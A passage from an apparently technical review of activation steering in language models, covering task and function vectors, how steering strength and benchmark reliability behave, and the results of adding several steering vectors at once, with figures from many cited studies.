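| Copying letters | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The letter task is the clearest case because the model scores 1.00 with ordinary examples, so it can evidently do the task. With the task vector, it could find the right letter but not reliably the right case, much as the blended example gives a mixture of both answers. Some other comparisons are weaker, such as the combined English–French task, where the model scored only 0.54 with ordinary examples, so its 0.35 with the vector partly reflects the task's difficulty.

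The theory also predicts an exception for copying, where y = x. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case where y = −x, which would require the model to store opposites as approximate negatives of each other. But "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions, so a vector that selects an existing routine for opposites would also succeed. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

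Using several vectors might help if one blended example is too few, but the measured gain was small. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained one to four ordinary examples. On the combined tasks, this scored 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than inserting a single vector, for instance 72.5% against 70.4% with four examples. Two suitably different examples fully solve a swap in the simplified model, so this result suggests that the vectors were too similar or that Llama did not use them as separate examples.

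### From linear attention to real models

The rank-one matrix result is a theorem, but applying it to Llama depends on the conjecture that a task vector acts as one example. The supporting proofs assume linear attention, randomly generated linear problems and weight matrices with certain entries fixed at zero. They identify points where the training gradient is zero, but do not show that a full language model ends up at one. The version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* published in 2026 describes the vector as a representative example "distilled" from the original examples, which implies a linear blend less strongly.

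Real models show some of the same behaviour. Dong and colleagues traced how tokens influence one another and found that the last arrow draws on all the example answers just before the layer where task vectors work best. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also reports that each example contributes a small task signal and that these signals approximately add, with clearer examples receiving more weight. This supports the blending half of the conjecture but does not establish that later layers use the blend as a rank-one map.

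For ordinary softmax attention, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived an exact formula for what examples do. An attention head outputs a weighted average over tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Let w be the share of the weight that falls outside the examples, u′ the head's output if the examples were hidden, and b the examples' own contribution. Then

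u = wu′ + b

The examples both shrink the existing output and add to it, and the change depends on the input. With w = 0.25 and b = (1, 1), an output of u′ = (4, 0) becomes (2, 1), a change of (−2, 1), while u′ = (0, 4) becomes (1, 2), a change of (1, −2). No constant vector added to this head's output produces both changes.

Xiong and colleagues built what they call a task operator by averaging w and b over a set of inputs, then applying these averages at every layer and at many tokens of prompts without examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, a task vector reached 88% accuracy at upper-casing, but task vectors and function vectors each reached only 6% at reversing a sequence, compared with 52% for the operator and 48% for prompting with examples. At removing duplicates, both kinds of vector scored 2%, the operator 28% and prompting with examples 38%. In Qwen3 8B, however, a function vector removed duplicates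 correctly 57% of the time, compared with 77% for prompting with examples.

Unlike a single vector, the operator rescales activations and acts in many places. Acting in many places matters a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the fixed words of the prompt template in Qwen3 4B, accuracy at reversal fell from 39% to 8%, even though the operator could still rescale. The failure of one vector at one token is therefore weak evidence about what constant vectors could do at many tokens.

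A poor score for an extracted vector also doesn't show that no vector would work. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find vectors that make the right answers more likely. Their vectors, added at one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 83% over seven tasks, compared with 38% for extracted task vectors and 37% for function vectors. Unlike the letter task, none of the seven combined a mapping with its inverse, so it is still unknown whether training could produce a vector that swaps upper and lower case.

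### Adding function vectors

If one vector can select one task, a sum of vectors might select a task that combines several. Todd and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-J and lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They built a vector for giving the capital of the last country from three other function vectors:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

Subtracting "first copy" is meant to cancel the instruction to use the first item and leave the instruction to find a capital. The table compares this sum with ordinary examples in the prompt and with a function vector extracted directly from the combined task.

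| Task on the last item | Examples | Extracted vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

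The summed vector beat the extracted vector on seven tasks and beat ordinary examples on three. It largely failed at antonyms, French, past tenses and plurals, although GPT-J got past tenses and plurals right about 90% of the time when given examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model uses complementary mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it.

Yang and colleagues added two trained vectors, one for translating English into French and one for making masculine words feminine. The sum turned "actor" into "actrice" more reliably than ordinary examples did. In vision-language models, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that the sum of subtask vectors approximates the vector for a complex task.

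These are real combinations, but the order of their parts does not matter. The capital of the last country is also the last of the countries' capitals, and "actor" can be translated before or after it is made feminine. A harder test would use operations that give different results in different orders, such as deleting the first word of a list and reversing the list. Starting from "A, B, C", deleting and then reversing gives "C, B", while reversing and then deleting gives "B, A". The sum of one vector per operation is the same in either order, so it could not distinguish the two instructions.

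### Where task representations appear

The order could come from using different vectors at different times. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina tested 3,096 tasks on Llama 3 8B in *One Task Vector is not Enough* and concluded that complex tasks rely on several vectors for particular subtasks. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined when such representations appear in three sizes of Gemma 3 in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*.

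Li and colleagues wrote the examples in their prompts as questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". Linear probes could identify the task from almost any of these formatting tokens. But when they copied activations into a prompt without examples, generally only those from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task, and those from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks. Here too, the activations contain information about a task without providing a usable way to control it.

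Even a vector from the right token often enabled only part of the task. When the model had to perform different operations on successive words, the vector supported the first operation, but accuracy fell on the later ones. Representations of the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers, though inserting those alone did not restore the full ability. Accuracy was sometimes higher on tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list. The vectors did not work at all on two tasks that involved counting colours or fruits among three words. With vectors from prompts containing 32 examples, the models recovered less than half the accuracy they had when given the examples.

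Li and colleagues recommend reinserting task representations at the boundaries between subtasks. The timing of the insertions would then set the order of the subtasks, but something outside the vectors would have to detect when each one was finished. Adding one vector at every token would keep its effect from fading but would not make the model move to the next subtask. The experiments used short tasks and intervened at a single layer, so a representation spread over several layers could last longer than the results suggest.

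### Counting the possible plans

One direction can also distinguish only a limited number of plans. If a plan has ten moves with four options each, there are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans, so specifying one takes 20 bits. A fixed steering direction has only one adjustable number, the strength α.

In principle, a single number can encode 20 bits if it has enough decimal places. But if α ran from 0 to 10, each plan would get an interval less than 0.00001 wide, and the model would have to respond differently to every interval. Widening the range of α helps only up to a point. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the later layers' total contribution stays bounded as α grows, because each layer normalises the size of its input. Once αv dominates the activation, raising α further mostly makes the activation longer, and normalisation removes that change. Text usually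 becomes incoherent well before α is that large, which narrows the useful range further.

This count applies to a fixed direction with adjustable strength. Choosing a new direction for each plan supplies much more information, since even one bit for each of 4,096 entries would be more than enough. An experimenter could do this with 40 directions instead of a million, using one for each of the four moves at each of the ten steps and adding the ten that make up the desired plan. These directions would carry the order in the same way as Ax + By. But they would work only if the model already had a mechanism for using them as steps, and the count does not show that it has one.

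Plans that respond to circumstances need more information than fixed ones. If the agent sees one of two signals before each of ten moves and can react differently to every history of signals, the plan must cover 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations. With four possible moves in each, an arbitrary policy takes 4,092 bits. Useful policies are usually far more regular and can be described more briefly. For example, "go wherever the key is" covers many situations in a few words because the listener already knows how to find things.

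### How a small signal can have large effects

The main reply to both the rank-one argument and the count is that the later layers are non-linear, so a small signal can switch on a complicated computation already stored in the model's weights.

A tiny network shows how. Let the input be (1, 0) or (0, 1), let s be a steering signal of 0 or 1, and let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The two outputs are

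- relu(x₁ − s) + relu(x₂ + s − 1)
- relu(x₂ − s) + relu(x₁ + s − 1)

When s is 0, the network copies its input. When s is 1, it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). Changing one number therefore selects a swap that no rank-one matrix can perform. The weights already contain the procedure for swapping, and s only selects it, so changing s would not produce the swap in a network that lacked the procedure.

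It is less certain whether steering vectors work this way in language models. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose their effect when added in late layers, and concluded that they trigger non-linear computation in the layers that follow. Yang and colleagues' trained vectors still had some effect in late layers, which weakens that inference. When the task was to label film reviews positive or negative, they also found that the later layers transform an added vector almost linearly. They fitted a matrix to this transformation and used it to build a substitute vector, which worked as well as the original in most layers. But the substitute was designed to raise the scores of both labels, and the model's choice between them still depended on the review. A linear effect may be enough to select a set of possible answers but not to start a long procedure.

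The state-tracking experiments by Shih and colleagues provide better evidence that a small change can have lasting effects. To redirect the model's next step, they had to change only one of an activation's 3,584 dimensions in the first version of the task and two in the second. In the second version, when the model wrote its own sequence of states, it continued from the altered state in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps. The effect also persisted in the first version, but less reliably. The model had already learned in training how to update the state, so the edit only had to supply the state itself.

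Shih and colleagues found no comparable state when they examined function vectors. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a state of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. Instead, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the two cases they studied most closely, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change produced by giving the model correct examples instead of shuffled ones. Scaled down to that length, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. These tasks required only short answers, such as a Spanish translation or a past tense, so there was no long behaviour for the vectors to start.

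## Benchmarks of single behaviours

Most tests of steering apply one vector to one behaviour and score one short reply. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a vector could control a plan, but failure is stronger evidence that it could not, because steering can fail in more ways when a goal has several parts.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering papers mostly reported averages. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs. They built a mean-difference vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets about the traits and opinions of AI assistants. For each question, they recorded the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line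 to the results. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had them. The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the behaviour matched "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", but the vectors still worked better for one option than the other. For example, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was "B". In some datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

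Steerability depended more on the choice of behaviour than on the choice of model. Steerability in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rank correlation of 0.77 with steerability in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Vectors that worked with the original prompts usually worked with altered ones too, but they transferred less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

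A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect without making the model's answer wrong. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 4, the model still prefers the intended answer. The share of inputs with reversed effects therefore measures how consistently a vector shifts the logit difference in the intended direction, and may overstate how many answers get worse.

### Differences that cancel

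*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Braun's thesis looks for the cause in the activations used to compute each vector.

Braun used cosine similarity to measure how closely the activation differences from individual training questions align with their average, the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

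Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), while (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0). All four differences have a length of about 3.16, which is 1.05 times the length of the average for the first pair and 3.16 times for the second. In Braun's data, this ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their mean cosine similarity to the average would be around 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable, so even the best vectors match individual questions only loosely.

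The other predictor is how far the two groups of activations overlap. Braun projected them onto the line through their averages and computed

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

If the averages are at −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap, so a push of 2 moves nearly every activation from one group into the other. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and an activation's position on the line is only weak evidence of which group it belongs to. Datasets with higher d′ were easier to steer.

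Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). However, they measured separation as the plain gap between positive and negative examples, which ignores the spread within each group.

Braun points out that his results are correlations, and that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour could cause both the agreement and the successful steering. He also compared seven formats for the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a final answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across formats, but no format worked consistently better, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. Adding instructions made the individual differences agree much more closely but did not make steering more reliable. Agreement alone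 is evidently not enough for reliable steering, and it may have risen only because the pairs now contained similar instructions.

Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it. His experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because he changed only the prompts, always averaged the differences, and used one layer of one model.

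### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak covered a wider range of behaviours and scored written answers. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged a behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or its absence, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers out of 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
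|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often failed for capital letters.

Bas and Novak's reading, that steering adjusts dispositions but cannot inject knowledge, fits the top and bottom rows well. It fits the other results less well, since talking like a pirate takes only a little vocabulary and writing in capitals takes no knowledge of the world. The ranking also depends on the steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, personas and formatting reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. They do not state which strength produced the category averages, so the low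 score for personas may partly reflect a poor setting. The low score for public figures is more believable because they also did worst in the strength experiment.

The high scores are also hard to interpret because Bas and Novak report no scores for the unsteered model. A chat model may already be agreeable and conscientious, in which case steering contributed only part of the 90.8. For hallucination, steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting, possibly in part because a model trained to be truthful resists a prompt that tells it to make things up.

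The way Bas and Novak built the vectors could explain much of the failure on public figures. Averaging over 20 questions keeps what the answers have in common and cancels what differs. Marie Curie's answers about her childhood and about radium might share a first-person voice, but they draw on different facts. The average could therefore lose those facts even if the activations for each answer contained them. A prompt avoids this problem because the name stays in the text, where attention heads can use it to retrieve the facts relevant to each question. Bas and Novak also acknowledge that other layers might suit some behaviours better than the one they used. In a test on the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples allowed stronger steering and gave better results.

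Function vectors are another reason to think steering might be able to elicit knowledge. A "country to capital" vector can make a model produce "Paris" when neither the vector nor the prompt contains the word. But the prompt does name France, so the vector only has to select the relation. A Marie Curie vector also has to supply the subject when the question doesn't mention her. Whether steering works may depend more on how much content the vector has to supply than on whether the target is a disposition or a piece of knowledge.

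### Across 36 models

Most of these results come from one or two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study tests how well steering carries over to new models, but it does not cover mean-difference vectors, so it does not directly check the findings on traits.

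The 11 tasks used pairs of words, such as antonyms, capitals and translations. Da Silva and colleagues compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
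|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The scores in the second and third rows are optimistic because they are the best from a search over settings. Even so, function vectors never recovered half the accuracy for about a quarter of combinations.

The search also shows that a bad setting can easily look like a failure of steering. Function vectors need only about ten attention heads in GPT-J, but in one version of Mistral 7B the vector for capitals had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The best layer and strength also varied between models. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so results from small models may understate how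 well the method works in larger ones.

### Why a stronger push stops working

When Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the behaviour usually became more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. Other studies have found the same inverted U in the behaviour.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a version of this curve for a simplified model in which the scores for the next token are a linear function of the activation. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the positive training texts minus its average after the negative ones. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, a mean-difference vector changes the probability of z to

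p(z, α) ∝ p(z, 0) · exp(α M(z))

Suppose the target is pirate talk and only three tokens are possible. Each unit of steering strength multiplies the weight of "ahoy" by 100 and the weight of "ship" by 10, and leaves "the" unchanged. The model then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Strength | "ahoy" | "ship" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 1% |

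"Ship" belongs to the target concept, but its probability rises and then falls as steering strength increases, because "ahoy" gains faster. At strength 2, the model would write "ahoy" almost every time, so its output would be neither good English nor convincing pirate speech.

By the general theorem, every token has a single peak, except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it, so there is a useful range where the target gains before the text collapses onto a few words. Experiments with real language models also showed the predicted pattern.

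The theorem assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that each context contains only one concept. It therefore explains repetitive text better than it explains a fluent answer to the wrong question. But it implies that the peak depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Since a model's own output becomes part of its context, the best strength could change during a long reply.

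### Damage to other abilities

In Bas and Novak's study, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. A model can evidently show a trait strongly in answers that are not very relevant to the question.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much broader test of such damage. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most methods had to make the model express each of 500 concepts. The tests covered expression of the concept, relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests.

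The table gives some results for the larger model on English prompts and 50 concepts. GPT-4o-mini scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model. A-PSR uses a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. RePS learns a direction by preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse replies. The random control is a mean-difference vector computed from training examples with shuffled labels.

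| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The mean-difference vector had less than half the effect of prompting and reduced relevance about ten times as much. RePS had three times the effect of the mean-difference vector at the same layer, which supports the suspicion that some reported failures are due to how researchers build their vectors. But RePS also reduced relevance more than any other method in the table.

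Yang, Jiang and colleagues combined eleven measures of damage into one score and compared it with the gain in concept expression at many strengths. Several steering methods increased concept expression more than the main prompting method did, but always with more damage. To check that this didn't depend on counting the eleven measures equally, they tried a million random weightings. In over 99% of them, no other method beat prompting on both effect and damage. That share fell to around 90% when a few measures received most of the weight.

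Steering mostly kept its effect on prompts in other languages but did more damage. For the mean-difference vector in the larger model, the gain in concept expression averaged 0.54 in four other languages, compared with 0.46 in English, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.38 to 0.67.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. In the smaller model, some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Because the effect depended on the vector's sign, the concept vectors probably overlap with directions that the model uses for the test. The results may not carry over to larger models or better-chosen layers, because they come from two fairly small models in one family and every single-layer method used layer 20.

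### What short replies leave untested

Braun, like Tan and colleagues, scored the choice between two answer tokens, and Da Silva and colleagues scored a single predicted token. A model cannot drift from a goal in an answer that short. Yang, Jiang and colleagues let the model write up to 128 tokens when they tested concept expression, but their judge checked only whether the concept was present. For a concept of keys and doors, such a judge could give full marks to a text in which someone opens the door before fetching the key. Their mathematics and instruction tests allowed up to 1,024 tokens but measured damage to other abilities, not whether the steered behaviour lasted.

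Model judges add some noise. In an earlier study that used the same judge and scoring scheme, five people each rated 30 steered replies. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the people's scores correlated with one another (0.57). This level of agreement is adequate for averages over many replies but not for deciding whether a single reply followed a plan. Bas and Novak also warn that a judge may score caricatures higher, because an exaggerated trait is easier to detect.

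Short tests can also make steering look worse than it is. When the model has to choose between A and B, a vector can fail because of which letter labels the right answer. This problem does not arise when the model writes freely.

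## Adding several steering vectors at once

If one vector makes a model formal and another makes it brief, the obvious way to get both is to add them together:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Formality and brevity do not depend on each other, so their steering vectors should be among the easier ones to combine. A method that fails to combine them is unlikely to work for goals whose parts depend on each other.

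### How vectors interfere

Vectors for different traits often overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly opposed each other. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46.

Let u and w be vectors of length 1 for "concise" and "expert". The component of their sum along u is

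u·(u + w) = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

and the component along w is the same. Each trait therefore gets just over half the push it would get alone. For "casual" and "empathetic" the figure is 1.46, so strengths that suit each vector alone would push too hard together.

Unequal vector lengths can make the problem worse. If w is three times as long as u, the component along u becomes 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, and the sum pushes the model away from being concise. At a cosine of −0.45, this reversal begins once one vector is about 2.2 times as long as the other. Ghasemi and colleagues found length ratios of up to 2.8 among vectors for personality traits at layer 7, but only 1.4 at layer 14, and the tone vectors differed less in length. They did not observe a reversal for "concise" and "expert", so this example is hypothetical.

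Multiplying u and w by 1.82 makes up for the loss by restoring a component of 1 along each. But their sum then has a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 if u and w were perpendicular and needed no scaling, and adding a longer vector tends to make text less coherent.

This arithmetic assumes that the model reads each trait along that trait's steering vector. In the earlier example from Garg and colleagues, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" had a cosine similarity of 0.71, but adding one did not change the reading of the other. A large cosine similarity therefore suggests that two behaviours may interfere, but does not measure how much they will.

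### Thirty-six writing traits

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested combinations drawn from a much larger set of traits. They built a mean-difference vector for each of 36 writing preferences, such as using similes or writing like a children's book, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they searched two layers and a range of strengths for the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

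Even single vectors worked much better for some traits than for others. In both models, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least steerable in both included rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, conditional expressions and third-person narration.

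Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and that models already tend to produce. Rhyme fits the first part, because it matters mainly at the ends of lines and each rhyming word depends on an earlier one, while a constant vector pushes every token in the same way. Other traits fit it less well. Third-person narration steered badly even though it runs through a whole text, but capitals for emphasis, which affect only some words, steered well. The second part explains why step-by-step structure was easy to steer. Chat models often write lists of steps anyway, so a vector may only need to select that behavior.

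They then applied two vectors at once in four ways. The first adds each vector at its own best layer. The second makes the vectors orthogonal before adding them, by removing the part of one that lies along the other. The third multiplies each vector by its own best strength and averages the results. The fourth, called "unit mean" in the table, scales every vector to length 1, averages them and applies a single shared strength. The table shows how far the average trait score fell compared with steering each trait alone. Both measures use a 100-point scale.

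| Method | Qwen, trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The first three methods overlap when two traits have different best layers, because orthogonalising and the tuned mean then both reduce to adding each vector at its own layer.

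The unit mean produced coherent text partly because it steered weakly. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to about twice the average length of a steering vector. Averaging two perpendicular vectors halves the push along each, so each trait receives about as much as one average-length vector would give it. With four perpendicular vectors, each trait receives half that. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that the strength should rise with the number of traits.

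One experiment applied up to four vectors at once while models did longer tasks, either summarising documents or writing emails. A judge rated how well the text matched each preference, from −2 to 2. Trait expression fell with every method as the number of vectors grew, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. A negative score means that the judge found the text at odds with the preferences, not necessarily that the vectors had reversed them.

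Interference may not be the only reason for these low scores. Some vectors, even when applied alone, worked much worse on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to tune them. A summary that combines step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book is also an odd thing to write, and the study has no prompted model for comparison.

### When plain addition works

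Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, where they argue that plain addition works reliably when each vector has a suitable layer and strength. They steered output language, conciseness and a third, safety-related attribute in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

For each attribute, they tried four layers and five strengths. The language vector generally worked best at the earliest of the four layers and the conciseness vector at the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6. They kept these settings when they combined the vectors.

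Steering for language and conciseness together worked less well than the overall conclusion suggests. Kang and colleagues scored this combination by the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answers. One low score lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54 instead of 0.7. On average, steering generally scored below a prompt that simply asked for a short answer in the target language. The results also varied widely between languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst.

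An answer can score as a success without addressing the whole question. In one successful example, the steered model was asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It answered in German that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in the right language, but it never mentions herd immunity.

The other combinations did better. Steering language and the third attribute together beat prompting on average in all four models, and so did steering all three attributes. In the three-way test, however, the prompted models often refused to answer, which made them easier to beat.

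Kang and colleagues propose that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. The vectors for their three attributes had cosine similarities close to zero, except for a slight positive similarity between language and conciseness in late layers. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. Simple interference does not obviously explain the weaker pair, because a small positive cosine should slightly strengthen both traits, not cancel them. Conciseness may also conflict with relevance because very short answers leave things out.

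### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different baselines. Subbiah and colleagues compared adding two vectors with adding each one alone, while Kang and colleagues compared adding two vectors with prompting. Two vectors can weaken each other and still work better than a prompt that the model refuses to follow. Kang and colleagues also got an unfavourable result when they combined two ordinary properties of text, which was their closest test to what Subbiah and colleagues did.

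The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining difference. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but Subbiah and colleagues tried only layers 16 and 20, well above the layer where Kang and colleagues steered language. Adding the vectors at different layers is not enough, though, since Subbiah and colleagues still lost 19 to 27 points that way. The earlier vector's effect also carries forward through the residual stream, so it still combines with the later vector.

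A more likely explanation is the strength at which each vector was added. Subbiah and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most trait expression while keeping coherence above a threshold. If one vector alone brings coherence close to that threshold, adding a second at full strength will probably bring it below. Kang and colleagues chose strengths by a score that included relevance, which may have left more room for additional vectors. They also studied three attributes with nearly orthogonal vectors, whereas a set of 36 writing styles probably contains many that overlap. Neither study tried its settings on the other's attributes, so these explanations remain untested.

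### Removing the overlap

The simplest fix is to subtract the overlap from one of the vectors, but this favours the unadjusted vector, so the result depends on which one the experimenter adjusts. With "concise" and "expert", removing the part of w that lies along u gives w + 0.45u. Adding u to this gives a sum with a component of 1 along u, but the component along w is only 0.35, compared with 0.55 when neither vector is adjusted.

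In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) treat the vectors equally. They also move each activation to a chosen position along the trait's direction, rather than adding the same amount to every activation. An activation that already shows the trait strongly therefore moves less.

Setting overlapping traits one after another creates a new problem, because setting the second can nearly undo the first. Suppose that the traits have directions u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and that an activation at (0, 0) should have position 1 along u and −1 along w. Setting u first gives (1, 0), and then setting w gives (0.04, −1.28), whose position along u is 0.04 instead of 1. In the reverse order, the result is (1, −0.8), whose position along w is −0.04 instead of −1.

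Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by writing the relevant part of the activation as au + bw and setting a and b directly. With a = 1 and b = −1, the result is (0.4, −0.8) in either order. Its positions along u and w are 0.4 and −0.4, so the method compromises between the traits instead of fully achieving both.

Their results on Llama 2 7B follow the same pattern. For pairs of closely related traits, they measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the strength of the other. The average variation was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with their method. When they set the traits one after another without orthogonalising, the variation averaged 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second.

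Setting also gave a wider range of control over a trait than plain addition, and orthogonalising added little. With the other trait at its low setting, the average range was 1.55 for addition and 3.22 for setting, with or without orthogonalising. With the other trait at its high setting, it was 1.79 for addition, 3.04 for setting and 3.51 for setting with orthogonalising. The main benefit of orthogonalising was that the order of the operations no longer mattered.

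The new method did not separate every pair of traits. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic, starting from scores of 61.5 for warmth and 85.0 for sycophancy. Plain addition lowered sycophancy to 51.5 but also lowered warmth to 30.0. The new method lowered sycophancy by the same amount but left warmth at 43.0, still far below its starting score. The researchers suspect that the traits are partly linked, and found that few of their training examples were clearly warm without being sycophantic.

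### Rotating within a shared subspace

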